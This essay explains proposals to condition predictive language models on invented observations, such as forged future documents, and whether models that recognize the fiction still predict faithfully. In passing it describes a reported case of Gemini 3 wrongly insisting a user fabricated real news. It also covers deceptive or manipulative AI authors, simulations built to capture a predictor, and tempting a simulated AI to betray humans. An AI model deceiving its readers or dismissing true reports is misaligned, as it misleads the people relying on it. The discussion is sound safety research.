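# Recognizing a scenario as fictional and predicting faithfully within it

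## Why anyone would give a model an invented observation

A language model is a computer program that estimates what comes next in a text. It can do this for text about things that never happened, and some proposals in AI safety (the study of how to keep powerful AI systems from doing serious harm) use that ability. For example, a researcher writes the first page of a scientific paper from a world where the science is decades ahead of ours, gives it to the model as though it were real, and reads what the model predicts for the remaining pages. But a capable model may recognize that the page is invented. A novelist can work out what follows from a premise she knows to be false. If a language model can do the same, these proposals can still work when it recognizes the invention. Otherwise, they probably only work on models too weak to be of much use.

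### Predicting what the cameras record

Developers start with a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text up to some point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next would have had a higher probability. This is the whole objective, but doing it well requires other abilities. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that continuing a worked answer to "What is 347 × 28?" requires the steps of multiplication, and that continuing a story about two ex-colleagues who want the same job requires some model of what each of them wants.

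*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists nine possibilities for what goes on inside a language model, from a loose collection of heuristics to a deceptive agent seeking power. Most of its analysis assumes that the model is a predictor, which estimates what text or data would come next and has no aims of its own. A predictor doesn't, for instance, give a slightly worse answer now to make later text easier to predict. The main reason the paper gives for hoping that training produces a predictor is simplicity. Once a system contains a good model of the world, "predict the data" takes very little extra to specify, whereas "satisfy human preferences" takes a lot. The paper presents this as an argument about likelihood, not a proof.

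Hubinger and colleagues use a camera as an analogy to explain what a language model predicts. A camera turns some part of the world into data, and for a language model the "camera" is the whole procedure that produced its training text. People write about some of what happens, some of that writing goes online, a program scrapes part of it, and filters remove part of what was scraped. The predictor estimates what this procedure would produce. To do this well, it needs to model both the world behind the text and how the world gets turned into text. It even has to infer a document's date, since training text doesn't arrive in chronological order.

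### Conditioning

Conditioning a model means giving it some text or data and taking its prediction of what accompanies or follows it. Typing a prompt is the usual way to do it. Write x for the text shown, y for a possible continuation, and w for a possible state of the world. An ideal predictor's answer is then

P(y | x) = Σ P(w | x) · P(y | w, x), summing over every w,

where P(w | x) is proportional to P(w) · P(x | w). The weight on a world depends on how probable that world was to begin with and on how readily it would have produced the text. The continuation is whatever those worlds would produce next, averaged by weight. Hubinger and colleagues call the step from text to world "back inference", and it can run against the order of time: if someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very probably there yesterday.

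The person who writes the prompt chooses x, while the model's information supplies w, and the two can fail to match in ways that are hard to foresee. Hubinger and colleagues use the first author, Evan Hubinger, as their example. Suppose a model has little information about him and its input reports that he has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A likely explanation is that he wanted to be near his family. If the model's data include the fact that he grew up there, a different explanation is needed, perhaps an earthquake, and the model would continue the same input differently.

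No one has found machinery inside a model that does this. In the discussion under the online version of the paper, Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that they don't expect a model to literally carry out back inference, and call it a conceptual handle. The formula sets the standard for good prediction, and how a real model approaches or misses that standard is an empirical question.

### The diamond in the vault

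The camera image comes from a thought experiment in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Cameras film a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts very accurately what they will show. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will stay in the vault, but the model predicts only the pictures. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes how a robber might tamper with the cameras or swap the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. In either case, the predicted picture would be the same as if nothing had happened.

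The limit applies to conditioning too. The owner can ask for a prediction given that the camera shows a diamond, but not given that the diamond is there. Hubinger and colleagues call the first kind of condition an observation conditional, meaning a condition on what the model is shown rather than on how the world is. With text, a researcher can put the words "New York Times" above an article but can't condition on the newspaper having published it. Attaching web addresses and dates to every training document would help, because prompts could then include them too, but an address is still an observation that somebody could have faked.

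In the notation above, people can set x but not w, so they can only pick an x that makes the w they want probable. This is awkward with an invented document, because the true explanation for the document is always that somebody made it up, and that explanation competes with the w they want.

### What planted observations are for

A planted observation is an invented piece of text or data given to a model as if it had been found in the world. People use one because a predictor returns what is likely, which is often not what is useful. In an example from the 2022 essay *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, a model asked for a lot of paperclips predicts that a person will go to a shop and buy them. This is reassuring to anyone worried about machines that pursue a goal at any cost, but less useful to someone who wants something no shop sells.

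Hubinger and colleagues ran into this with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of 2022. They wanted alignment research, meaning work on how to get AI systems to do what people intend, and prompted the model with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The continuation began by regretting that no single solution exists. As a forecast of what a paper with that title would contain, this is quite sensible. They then put the words "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title, and the continuation announced a full solution and outlined one. Whether the second text was the best the model could do or only a prediction of a document that claims a lot, the experimenters couldn't tell. (The model had also had further training as an assistant, which muddies things.)

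A planted observation can be as small as three added words. *Conditioning Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) proposes a much larger one. Its prompt describes a world where, in the year 2000, humanity bans research on machine learning capabilities, classifies chips with more than 10,000 transistors as controlled substances, and begins spending 2 percent of world output on the alignment problem. These policies last two thousand years. In the year 4000, researchers publish a textbook, with proofs, on how to build safe superhuman AI. Over the next century, independent readers and proof-checking machines review it and find it correct. The prompt ends where the textbook should begin, and the model writes the textbook.

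If the method worked, people today would get the results of research that nobody has had time to do. The predicted authors would be human, so the reader wouldn't have to trust an artificial agent with goals of its own. The prompt includes a ban on AI research largely to keep such agents out of the predicted world. Hubinger and colleagues also argue that a model trained to copy existing researchers shouldn't be expected to surpass them, while a predictor can extrapolate to researchers who never lived but would have under the stated conditions.

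Jermyn acknowledges that the scheme depends on the assumption that the model remains a good model of the world regardless of what anyone conditions it on. This assumption is mild for a prompt about rain next Tuesday, but very strong for one about a two-thousand-year ban on chips that begins in a year the training data cover in detail.

### Noticing the invention, and predicting well anyway

No such ban began in 2000, and any model trained on recent text has plenty of evidence of that. A document that reports the ban probably comes from a novel, a thought experiment, or a researcher writing a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues saw early hints of this kind of sensitivity when they gave another GPT-3.5 model excerpts from newspaper articles and asked whether each was authentic. The model often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. It was inconsistent, though.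 It could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snowy weather in New York even with a July date. They concluded only weakly that the model treated text from the future as fiction, which seems right given such mixed evidence. They were more confident about the longer run, and doubted that any attempt to disguise prompts as genuine observations would succeed against a powerful model.

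Recognizing a document as fake might ruin a model's prediction, because the most likely continuation of a fake is more fake text. Hubinger and colleagues thought it at least plausible that a model could identify its input as a prompt and still output what would most likely follow had the document been real. Using separate terms for recognizing a scenario as fictional and predicting faithfully within it helps distinguish these possibilities.

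A model recognizes a scenario as fictional when it treats the scenario as probably invented. This can heavily affect its probabilities even if its output never mentions it. A model predicts faithfully when its predictions match what would follow if the premise were true, however likely the model rates the premise. A statement that is true of our world can therefore be an unfaithful prediction.

Suppose someone plants a newspaper page from 2010 reporting that an earthquake has destroyed the Panama Canal for good, and asks for a trade-journal article from 2015 about shipping goods from Shanghai to New York. All four combinations can occur:

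- The model doesn't notice and predicts faithfully. It treats the page as genuine, and the article describes ships going through Suez and containers crossing the United States by rail.
- The model notices and predicts faithfully. Its training data are full of ships passing through the canal after 2010, so it gives the page a high probability of being made up. It produces the article about Suez and the railways all the same.
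- The model notices and predicts unfaithfully. It continues with the next chapter of a disaster thriller, or with further instructions from whoever wrote the prompt.
- The model doesn't notice and predicts unfaithfully. It treats the page as genuine, yet the article mentions a queue of ships at the canal in 2014.

The queue of ships is an example of leakage, in which knowledge of the actual world shapes a prediction about a world where that knowledge should be absent. A model could also get the prediction wrong simply because it is bad at shipping economics.

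A model can write the same good article whether or not it recognized the scenario as fictional, so the quality of the output doesn't reveal whether it did. The quality is also hard to judge. There is no real 2015 without a Panama Canal to compare the article with, and Hubinger and colleagues can suggest only loose checks, such as whether events in the predicted world unfold the way events generally do.

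### Base models and assistants

So far "the model" has meant a predictor, but the systems most people use have had a good deal of further training. A base model is trained only to predict text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) says that it "fundamentally" treats instructions as text to complete. Verma (2026) explains in *What Broke & Why* that a base model asked for the capital of France may reply with a question about the capital of Germany, since quiz questions tend to come in lists.

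Turning a base model into an assistant usually takes several further stages of training, called post-training. Developers first train the model to imitate examples of instructions paired with good responses. They may then train it on people's preferences between pairs of its own answers, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model learns to score answers as people would and the first learns to earn high scores. Increasingly, they also have the model attempt tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and reinforce the attempts that succeed. Both kinds of reinforcement learning raise the expected reward of text the model itself writes, whereas the base model's training raised the probability of text that others had written.

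Today's leading systems are made this way. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) is typical. It reports that post-training followed pretraining and aimed to make the model an assistant whose behavior fits a written statement of values.

The change makes models measurably worse at prediction. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared base models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families with RLHF versions of the same models on nine collections of text. The RLHF versions were consistently worse at predicting the next token, even on collections of assistant conversations, and further training on the target texts didn't close the gap. On text they had generated themselves, the RLHF versions gave the top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. These models are old, and the size of the effect may well differ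 in current ones.

Researchers disagree about how much of the predictor survives post-training. Developers commonly penalize a model for drifting far from its base model during reinforcement learning, so *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes the process as redistributing probability within what the base model already had. Verma found something similar in small-scale runs, where accuracy on the first attempt rose by about two points while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. Hubinger and colleagues' "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" holds that an RLHF model is still a predictor, with a particular condition built in. They call the hypothesis plausible but uncertain. Marks and colleagues hold a related view, that the model still predicts a character, the Assistant, whose personality post-training has refined,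 but they are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior this explains.

The difference between base models and assistants matters in practice for planted observations. Given the first page of an invented paper, a base model continues the paper, while an assistant produces what the Assistant would say in response, which might be the rest of the paper or a polite remark that no such paper exists. A staged scenario can also change what an assistant chooses to do, as distinct from what it predicts. A result about faithful prediction in one kind of model therefore needs to be checked again in the other.

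## The argument that recognition ruins the prediction

The worry about recognition comes down to three premises:

1. A capable model will usually notice that a planted observation is invented.
2. Having noticed, it predicts what follows in invented texts of that kind. It might predict a longer prompt, the rest of a parody, the next entry in a database of prompts, or more output from another AI.
3. Such texts don't continue the way the counterfactual world would.

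If all of this is true, the output gives a researcher no reliable information about the counterfactual world. Hubinger and colleagues discuss each step, mostly under the heading "Some minor challenges". They expect these problems to make the method less useful, perhaps useless, but not to cause a catastrophe.

It's tempting to think that noticing does the damage by itself. A short calculation shows that it doesn't.

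### How recognition changes a probability

Take the planted newspaper page from 2010 that reports the permanent loss of the Panama Canal, and call it x. A researcher wants to know whether a trade-journal article from 2015 would report that freight rates had tripled. Call that report y. Let r be the probability the model gives to the page being invented. "Genuine" will mean that the newspaper printed the page and the canal really is gone, ignoring the small chance that the newspaper made a mistake. The law of total probability then splits the model's answer into two cases, each weighted by how likely it is:

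P(y | x) = r × P(y | x, invented) + (1 − r) × P(y | x, genuine)

The researcher wants P(y | x, genuine). Subtracting it from both sides gives the distortion, which is how far the model's answer lies from the one the researcher wanted:

distortion = r × [P(y | x, invented) − P(y | x, genuine)]

Suppose freight rates triple in 30 percent of the worlds where the canal really is gone, but in 90 percent of invented articles, because people who write about disasters like them to have large effects. If r, the model's probability that the page is invented, is 0.95, its answer is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.87, far above the correct 0.30. If rates tripled in only 30 percent of invented articles, the model's answer would be 0.30 for any value of r.

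Recognition alone therefore distorts nothing. It puts weight on the difference between invented texts and the counterfactual world, and where there is no difference the weight doesn't matter. Here are the model's answers for a few values, with P(y | x, genuine) fixed at 0.30:

| Probability that the page is invented (r) | Answer if P(y \| x, invented) = 0.90 | Answer if it is 0.40 | Answer if it is 0.30 |
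|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

A forger who lowers r from 0.95 to 0.50 still gets an answer of 0.60. Someone who leaves r at 0.95 but finds a prompt whose invented continuations are more realistic can do better.

"Invented" covers several kinds of text, which distort the prediction by different amounts. Suppose the model's 0.95 probability that the text is invented consists of 0.60 for a serious scenario exercise, 0.25 for a thriller and 0.10 for a longer prompt. Rates triple in 32 percent of the scenario exercises and 90 percent of the thrillers. The longer prompt mostly continues with instructions, so it mentions tripled rates only 5 percent of the time. If the right value is 30 percent, the distortion is 0.60 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.60 − 0.10 × 0.25, or about 0.14. Almost all of it comes from the thriller, and the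 longer prompt offsets a little of it. An answer can therefore be close to the right value because errors cancel, so a researcher learns little from checking one number.

The blend also looks different when the model writes text instead of reporting a probability. An ideal predictor with r at 0.95 writes an article from the invented branch about nineteen times in twenty and one from the genuine branch about once in twenty, rather than mixing the two in each article. As the article grows, its text provides more evidence about which branch it came from, so an article that starts as a thriller tends to stay one.

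Hubinger and colleagues came across what may be an instance of this. They gave a GPT-3.5 model the title "The future of AI", and it wrote a bland article that ended by attributing itself to "an AI writer". When they put the byline at the top instead, the model filled in the name Sophia. Perhaps the model treated its own bland prose as evidence of an AI author, or perhaps a byline at the bottom is more common on AI-written articles. The model had also had some training as an assistant, which could have made it more likely to call itself an AI.

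This arithmetic describes a pure predictor. An assistant can object to the page, refuse the task or play along, and the formula has no term for those choices.

### Whether an invented page can pass as real

How sure will the model be that a page is invented? The odds are

r / (1 − r) = P(x, invented) / P(x, genuine),

where each term is the probability that the page exists and came about in that way. For the two-thousand-year ban on chips that begins in the year 2000, the bottom of the fraction is almost zero, and no amount of skill in writing the page will help with that. For a modest premise, such as an unreported meeting between two researchers, the bottom is much larger, and the quality of the forgery starts to matter. Hubinger and colleagues add that the top of the fraction is likely to grow too, since training data will probably contain more and more examples of people prompting predictive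 models.

Hubinger and colleagues consider several ways to make a page more convincing. One is to label the page with a reliable site's web address and a date, which works best if the training documents carry such labels too. They suggest that developers publicly commit to never mislabeling training text, while still allowing themselves to mislabel prompts. This makes the label stronger evidence of where the page came from. But a model that has learned that people write prompts with false labels can still assign some probability to the label being false.

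A discriminator, a second model trained to distinguish real inputs from prompts, could filter out unconvincing pages before the main model sees them. This works only if the discriminator is as good as the main model at distinguishing them. Developers might also remove whatever contradicts the premise from the training data, so that the premise no longer looks absurd. This would fail if the model learned about the removal and predicted what a filtered collection of text would contain.

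Hubinger and colleagues doubt that any of this will fool a strong model, because checking is often far easier than forging. Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can multiply two candidate factors and compare the result with RSA-2048 almost instantly, but nobody is known to have found the factors. A genuine page from a future in which somebody has found them could include them, but someone forging that page today doesn't know them. If the forger makes some up, the model can catch the mistake with one multiplication.

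The forger could leave the factors out and let the model average over what they might be. This is sensible, and it also works for other things that are hard to fake, such as a full camera image from the future. But if a page lacks exactly what a forger couldn't supply, the gaps are themselves a clue. Hubinger and colleagues raise this in a footnote, and also think it would be hard to be confident of having left out everything that is hard to fake.

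Leaving things out conflicts with another piece of their advice. To stop the model from taking an invented textbook for a parody, they recommend adding observations: the textbook is online on several days other than April 1, reliable newspapers cover it, and researchers endorse it with cryptographic signatures. *Conditioning Generative Models* instead leaves details out of a prompt meant to tempt a simulated AI called Alice into betraying humans. It includes very little about why a country would cooperate with her, because every extra detail is one more chance for Alice to notice something wrong. Alice is a character the model writes, so her suspicions aren't the model's, but the model could notice the same mistakes.

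By the odds formula, a detail makes a page more believable only if genuine pages have it more often than invented ones do. Any forger can avoid April 1, so a different date is weak evidence that a page is genuine. A cryptographic signature is stronger evidence because it's easy to check and very hard to fake without the signer's key. To get real signatures on an invented page, the researcher would need colleagues willing to sign something false, and a model with information about such favors would give the signatures less weight.

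The early evidence on noticing is now mostly of historical interest. The model in the tests with future-dated news, text-davinci-002, accepted snow in July and also a story about the Democrats' success in midterm elections dated to an odd-numbered year, when no midterms take place. So it reacted to the date but missed fairly obvious signs of forgery. Hubinger and colleagues had once used a future date in a prompt to get better alignment research out of a model, but they removed the example after these tests because they were no longer convinced that the date had any real effect.

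Almost three years later, Google's Gemini 3 had nearly the opposite problem. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* gives a first-hand account of asking the model to edit a newsletter. The system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's text, gave the correct date, November 18, 2025. Gemini 3 treated that date as being in the future and GPT-5, which OpenAI had already released, as made up, so it treated the newsletter as fiction. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* (2025) reports a similar exchange with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. When he showed the model real news articles and Wikipedia entries from 2025, it insisted that he had generated them and pointed out supposed "dead giveaways".

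A commenter on *Gemini's hypothetical present* wondered whether this was a side effect of training the model to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker slips text into a model's input to take control of it. That seems possible, though nobody in the discussion had tested it. Whatever the cause, a model can assign an r near 1 to a real page. The distortion formula still applies, so if the rest of the argument is right, a model that does this will also make bad predictions from true reports of recent events.

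Gemini 3 called the newsletter fictional but still edited it for flow, clarity and consistency, within what it called "this imagined future". This is weak evidence, because editing requires much less prediction than working out what happens next, but in this case the model took the premise to be false and carried on with the task.

### What a model does once it has noticed

Hubinger and colleagues mostly give up on hiding the prompt and hope instead that the model will respond to it in the right way. They describe two ways a trained model could generalize when it knows somebody has prompted it with X. It might predict what its "cameras" would most likely show given X, which is what the researcher wants. Or it might predict what comes next in the prompt, such as further instructions from whoever wrote it. They are quite uncertain which one a developer would get.

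Training data can't easily determine whether a model learns to continue a document as its training corpus would or as the document's actual source would. Every training document really was in the corpus, so both rules lead to the same continuation for every training example. They lead to different continuations when a researcher types in a page that was never in the corpus. Which rule the model then follows depends on the inductive biases of the training process, meaning its tendency to produce one rule rather than another when both fit the data.

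Hubinger and colleagues connect this to how the model represents its cameras. A model might have a fixed, physical understanding of them, such as "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022". It may be unsure about details, but it considers only real ways of collecting data from the real world. Or it might keep an open list of hypotheses about where its data come from and infer the source from the input.

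The open list makes the second premise much more plausible. A researcher typing at a keyboard is a possible source of text, and for a strange enough page it's by far the best explanation. A model with an open list would resemble Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method that considers every computable process that could have generated the data and gives simpler processes more weight. One of those processes is a simulation of our world. If the model inferred that its data came from a simulation, it might predict sudden changes by whoever runs the simulation. Future AIs might even run such simulations to influence the model's predictions. Hubinger and colleagues call this "anthropic capture" and rank it among the major challenges. They see little hope of fixing it with a better prompt, since anything in a prompt could also happen inside a simulation.

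A fixed camera would rule out the simulation and the keyboard, since neither is a website from 2015 to 2022. It wouldn't rule out fiction, parodies or thought experiments, which often appear on websites. Even a model with a perfectly physical camera could conclude that a page about a destroyed canal most likely comes from a website that publishes fiction. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about collections of prompts, which people also post online. They suggest adding evidence that the text isn't from such a collection, or removing prompts from the training data. So even the generalization they hope for isn't quite faithful prediction, because the model would predict what follows if this page appeared on the web, while the researcher wants to know what follows if the canal is gone.

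It isn't clear that training would produce even the fixed camera. The main reason to expect a predictor at all was that "predict the data" is a simple goal. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that the model also needs some notion of which data it is predicting, and that the simplest notion is probably the open-ended one. A model that excludes simulated cameras must store extra information about what counts as a camera. They suggest collecting training data in as straightforward a way as possible, so that the correct description of it is short. They think researchers will have to look inside real models, rather than rely on theory, to find out how those models translate the world into text.

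A model also needs to know something about itself before it can conclude that somebody is prompting it. Hubinger and colleagues called this knowledge situational awareness and wrote that it is "only minimally relevant" to predicting training text. In a comment on the post, Jacob Pfau replied that this is in tension with their worry about anthropic capture, and that knowing about the training process should become more useful as developers clean their data more carefully. Hubinger agreed that it has some use in pretraining but thought it mattered less there than in reinforcement learning, where a model acts directly in the world. A model might use it to predict how people choose training documents, or what its own text looks like if some of it is in the data. On this view, a base model may be slower than an assistant to recognize a prompt as a prompt, but a strong one should eventually do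 so.

#### When the model takes the text for its own

People usually generate text by feeding a model's output back in as input, so the model may treat what it is reading as its own writing. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the need to predict correctly then no longer constrains the answer, because the model is predicting its own output and almost any continuation would be correct.

The algebra here is a little surprising. Let s be the probability the model gives to having written the text itself, g the right answer if it didn't, and q the answer it gives. If the model wants its answer to be consistent, it needs

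q = s × q + (1 − s) × g.

For any s below 1, the only solution is q = g, so a perfect reasoner that only suspects it wrote the text still gives the right answer. But if the model makes a small error e in evaluating the right-hand side, the solution becomes q = g + e / (1 − s). At s = 0.95, the error in the answer is twenty times as large as e. At s = 1, every value of q is a solution, which is the case Hubinger and colleagues describe.

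They again hope the model will generalize by predicting what would follow if the text existed on the internet, regardless of who wrote it. They also doubt, as before, that anyone can prevent a strong model from recognizing its own writing, because that is probably easier than producing text indistinguishable from real text.

#### A footnote on belief

Hubinger and colleagues come close to rejecting the whole argument in a footnote, where they write that predicting a counterfactual should work whether or not the model "truly believes" that it is in one. In the formula, r can be anything, as long as the model's answer follows P(y | x, genuine).

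The footnote is a bit less impressive in context. The surrounding passage is about self-fulfilling prophecies, where a model's prediction changes the outcome it predicts. If researchers avoid this by asking only about the past, the model must believe that the period is past, or it may try to influence events. If they ask about a world without AI, the model only has to work out what happens in that world, whatever it believes about its own situation. The footnote assumes that the model does work this out, and gives no reason to expect it.

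Elsewhere the paper is more cautious. It considers taking a model trained on data up to 2022 and conditioning it on a nuclear war in 2020. The model might take this as a request for a counterfactual past, or it might conclude that the world it is predicting is fictional or that deceptive superintelligences had manipulated the past. Hubinger and colleagues say the proposal is dangerous without a good understanding of what the model is doing. So the footnote is best read as a statement of what faithful prediction would achieve, and the evidence for it has to come from somewhere else.

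We can expect some progress for commercial reasons. A model that responds to every question by extending it is useless to customers, so Hubinger and colleagues expect AI companies to fix the problem whether or not they care about safety. Companies have largely fixed its crudest form, since an assistant asked for the capital of France answers Paris. But customers rarely need a model that works out the consequences of a false newspaper page while recognizing that the page is false, and training a model to answer questions doesn't obviously teach it to do this.

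### When invented texts follow the premise anyway

Even if the second premise holds, and the model notices that the page is invented and continues it as an invention, the prediction may still be good. Insurers and military planners write invented scenarios to find out what would happen, and an exam question about a closed canal has a right answer. If the planted page reads like the start of such an exercise, P(y | x, invented) should be close to P(y | x, genuine), though the imagined author's knowledge of shipping limits how close. Stories are less helpful because writers choose events partly for their effect on readers.

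Even a longer prompt need not ruin the prediction. A researcher who invents one page of a newspaper to learn about shipping might well invent a second, and would try to make it follow from the first. If the model predicts that second page, its output is roughly right, though for an odd reason. If it predicts a list of formatting instructions, the output is worthless, but the failure is easy to see.

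A parody is worse because it can look a lot like the real thing. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", a title that would suit either a serious prompt or an April Fools' joke. A model that continues the joke might write a table of contents, a preface and several confident chapters, all in the right style.

Video has a similar problem. If a researcher shows a model invented footage in which objects move in slightly impossible ways, the model may infer that the footage is from an animated film, where people routinely survive falls that would kill them in reality. Having a second AI make more convincing footage might help, but the model could recognize that AI's work and start predicting more of it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest using the second AI only as a judge. The researcher conditions on the judge reporting that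 a scene contains a dog, without supplying a picture of one, so there is no faulty picture for the model to notice. But the condition is still only an observation, and any scene that fools the judge would also satisfy it.

How much an invented text differs from the counterfactual world depends heavily on what the researcher wants to know. Someone imagining a closed canal can draw on existing knowledge of ships, ports and railways. With a textbook from the year 4000, an author can plausibly invent the cover, the history and the reactions of reviewers, but doesn't know the actual contents, so the proofs will be limited to what a present-day author can write.

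Let y be the event that the textbook's third chapter contains a correct proof of something nobody today can prove, and suppose, for illustration, that P(y | x, genuine) is 0.8 and P(y | x, invented) is 0.001. If r is 0.95, the model produces such a proof about 4 percent of the time, assuming it can find one at all. That might be enough for a proof that a computer can check, since the researcher could keep sampling until one passed. But r for a textbook from the year 4000 would be far closer to 1. And Hubinger and colleagues note that almost nothing people want from a powerful AI comes in a form that anyone knows how to verify formally.

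This is a problem for the original proposal, because researchers wanted planted observations mainly to get work that nobody today could do, and invented texts are the poorest substitute for real ones in those cases. The third premise is much weaker for ordinary questions, such as what would follow from a closed canal or a different election result.

Text from another AI is an exception to the limit on present-day authors. Hubinger and colleagues compare records of two exceptionally strong chess games, one from 1990 and one from 2022. The players in the first were almost certainly exceptional humans, while at least one player in the second was almost certainly a computer. Similarly, the better the research in a prompt, the stronger the evidence that an AI wrote it. The continuation might then be very capable, but the model would be predicting what an AI would write, perhaps even an AI trying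 to mislead its readers. Such a text could follow from its premise in every technical detail and still be unsafe to read. Hubinger and colleagues treat this problem as the first of their major challenges.

### Knowing which condition a prompt imposes

A researcher sees only the blended answer in the output, and that one number isn't enough to determine the formula's three unknowns. An answer of 0.87 could come from a model that assigns a high probability to the page being invented and gives tripled freight rates a probability of 0.90 in invented articles and 0.30 in genuine ones. It could equally come from a model that estimates 0.87 for the real counterfactual world and ignores whether the page is fake.

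This difficulty has become one of the main objections to the approach. In 2024 Rubi Hudson, a co-author of the 2023 paper, defended the approach in *The Case for Predictive Models*. Hudson grants that a model that predicts the real world "can't necessarily predict hypotheticals", and that predicting unlikely events or alternate pasts may require more training. Hudson also points out that many other uses of predictive models, such as forecasting the results of a policy a government is considering, don't require an invented past.

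The formula helps explain why extra training is needed. When r is 0.999, the genuine case gets only a thousandth of the weight in the model's answer. A model could predict very badly what would follow from a genuine page and be penalized very little, so ordinary training does little to correct those mistakes directly. The model might still get the answer right by applying what it knows about shipping, earthquakes and prices from cases that did happen, but whether it does is an empirical question.

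A commenter on the essay argued that conditioning has an advantage over ordinary training methods only if researchers understand exactly which condition their prompt imposes. In practice, they would probably try many prompts and keep the ones whose outputs looked best. Selecting outputs that look good without knowing why is roughly what reinforcement learning does, so the advantage would disappear. The commenter also thought it plausible that models would detect that they were AIs and then perform only about as well as GPT-3.5, presumably because that is how the AIs in their training data write. This would be the most damaging case of the second premise, because the model could do better but would correctly predict a text of lower quality.

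Hudson mostly agreed with the criticisms as they apply to current language models, but expects developers to build much larger models anyway and thinks someone should work out the particular dangers of powerful predictors before those models arrive. The commenter replied that using only conditioning would mean waiting for a larger and riskier model to do work that a smaller one could already do with other methods. Neither offered a way to tell which condition a prompt imposes. For planted observations this seems to be the more basic problem, because a researcher who can't tell whether the model is predicting a world or a parody of it gains little from a cleverer prompt.

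*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that would avoid this difficulty because its training data distinguish claims from facts. A preprocessing stage turns each ordinary document into a record that some author, at some time and place, claimed x. The statement x is a separate true-or-false variable, and the predictor estimates the probability that it is true. Only direct measurements, completed computations and proven statements go into the data as facts.

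With such a predictor, a researcher would not have to forge a newspaper. They could state as a fact about the world that the canal was destroyed in 2010, and ask for the probability that freight rates tripled given that fact. Since there would be no page to recognize as fake, the answer would be the prediction for the genuine case and would not depend on r.

So far this is only a design. Bengio and colleagues specify what the preprocessing stage has to achieve but give no finished algorithm for it, and sorting a web's worth of text into claims and facts is a large part of the difficulty. They also note that wording alone can't determine what a factual statement means to the predictor, and that the meaning has to come from the wider pattern of evidence in the data. The data contain a lot of evidence relevant to a destroyed canal, including other blocked routes and other earthquakes, but very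 little relevant to two thousand years without computer chips. Stating a premise as a fact also leaves open how the world came to be that way, which can greatly affect what happens next.

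## How people reason from a premise they know to be false

Novelists know their premises are false because they invented them, and they still work out what would follow. How they do this, and how accurately, is less obvious. Philosophers have tried to state the rules that readers and writers follow, and psychologists have studied how children do something similar in pretend play.

### What a story contains beyond its text

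According to Londonist's *Mapping The London Of Sherlock Holmes*, Arthur Conan Doyle's detective stories have no Whitechapel, Bethnal Green or Hackney. Readers still assume that these East End districts exist in Holmes's London and are full of people, even though Doyle never sends Holmes there.

David Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, proposed a rule for this. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. Lewis considers only the worlds where somebody tells the story as known fact, so that Watson, the narrator, really is reporting what he saw. Of those, he takes the ones that differ least from ours, and whatever holds in them is true in the story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) gives the exact version, which Lewis calls Analysis 1. Leaving aside stories that no possible world could contain, it amounts to this:

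Whether a claim is true in a story depends on the possible worlds where someone tells the story as known fact. The claim is true in the story if and only if some such world where the claim holds differs less from the actual world, on balance, than every such world where it doesn't.

Holmes's London includes Whitechapel because worlds with Whitechapel are closer to ours than worlds without it, which would need a different map and history. By the same reasoning, Holmes has a liver, though the stories never mention it. Whether his liver is average-sized has no answer, because worlds where it is and worlds where it isn't are equally close to ours.

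Lewis's condition is very similar to the "genuine" case in the distortion formula, where the newspaper printed the page and the canal really is gone. In both cases the text exists and its author is reporting something that happened. Lewis's rule doesn't use the probability that the text is invented, so a reader who is certain that Holmes never lived can apply it as well as one who believes he did. But the rule only sorts statements into true, false and undetermined, and a predictor needs probabilities.

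Analysis 1 also counts facts that nobody knows as true in the fiction. If Napoleon had exactly 100,001 hairs on his head at the battle of Austerlitz, then he also had 100,001 in the Holmes stories. That result is harmless, but the same feature causes a problem in "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", where Holmes concludes that a snake climbed down a bell-rope and killed the victim. Many readers think that Doyle meant a Russell's viper, and Lewis considers the objection that a Russell's viper can't climb ropes. If the objection is right and the closest worlds have the same snakes as ours, Analysis 1 implies that Holmes got the case wrong.

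Lewis therefore offers Analysis 2, which starts from what the author's community openly believed. A belief is open if nearly everyone in the community holds it, nearly everyone thinks the others hold it, and so on. The story's worlds are the ones closest to a world where all those beliefs are true. Doyle's readers saw nothing wrong with the snake, so Holmes is right after all. But the analysis also implies that God exists in every Victorian novel that doesn't discuss the matter, because Victorian England openly believed in God.

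Kendall Walton's book *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990) draws a similar contrast without using possible worlds. Let p₁, …, pₙ be the things the story itself makes evident.

- By the reality principle, q is true in the story if and only if q would have been the case had p₁, …, pₙ been the case.
- By the mutual belief principle, q is true in the story if and only if people in the society it came from mutually and openly believed that q would have been the case had p₁, …, pₙ been the case.

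Walton treats both as rules of thumb and doubts that any single principle covers everything critics do. But *Fictional truth* defends the reality principle as a general rule against its counterexamples.

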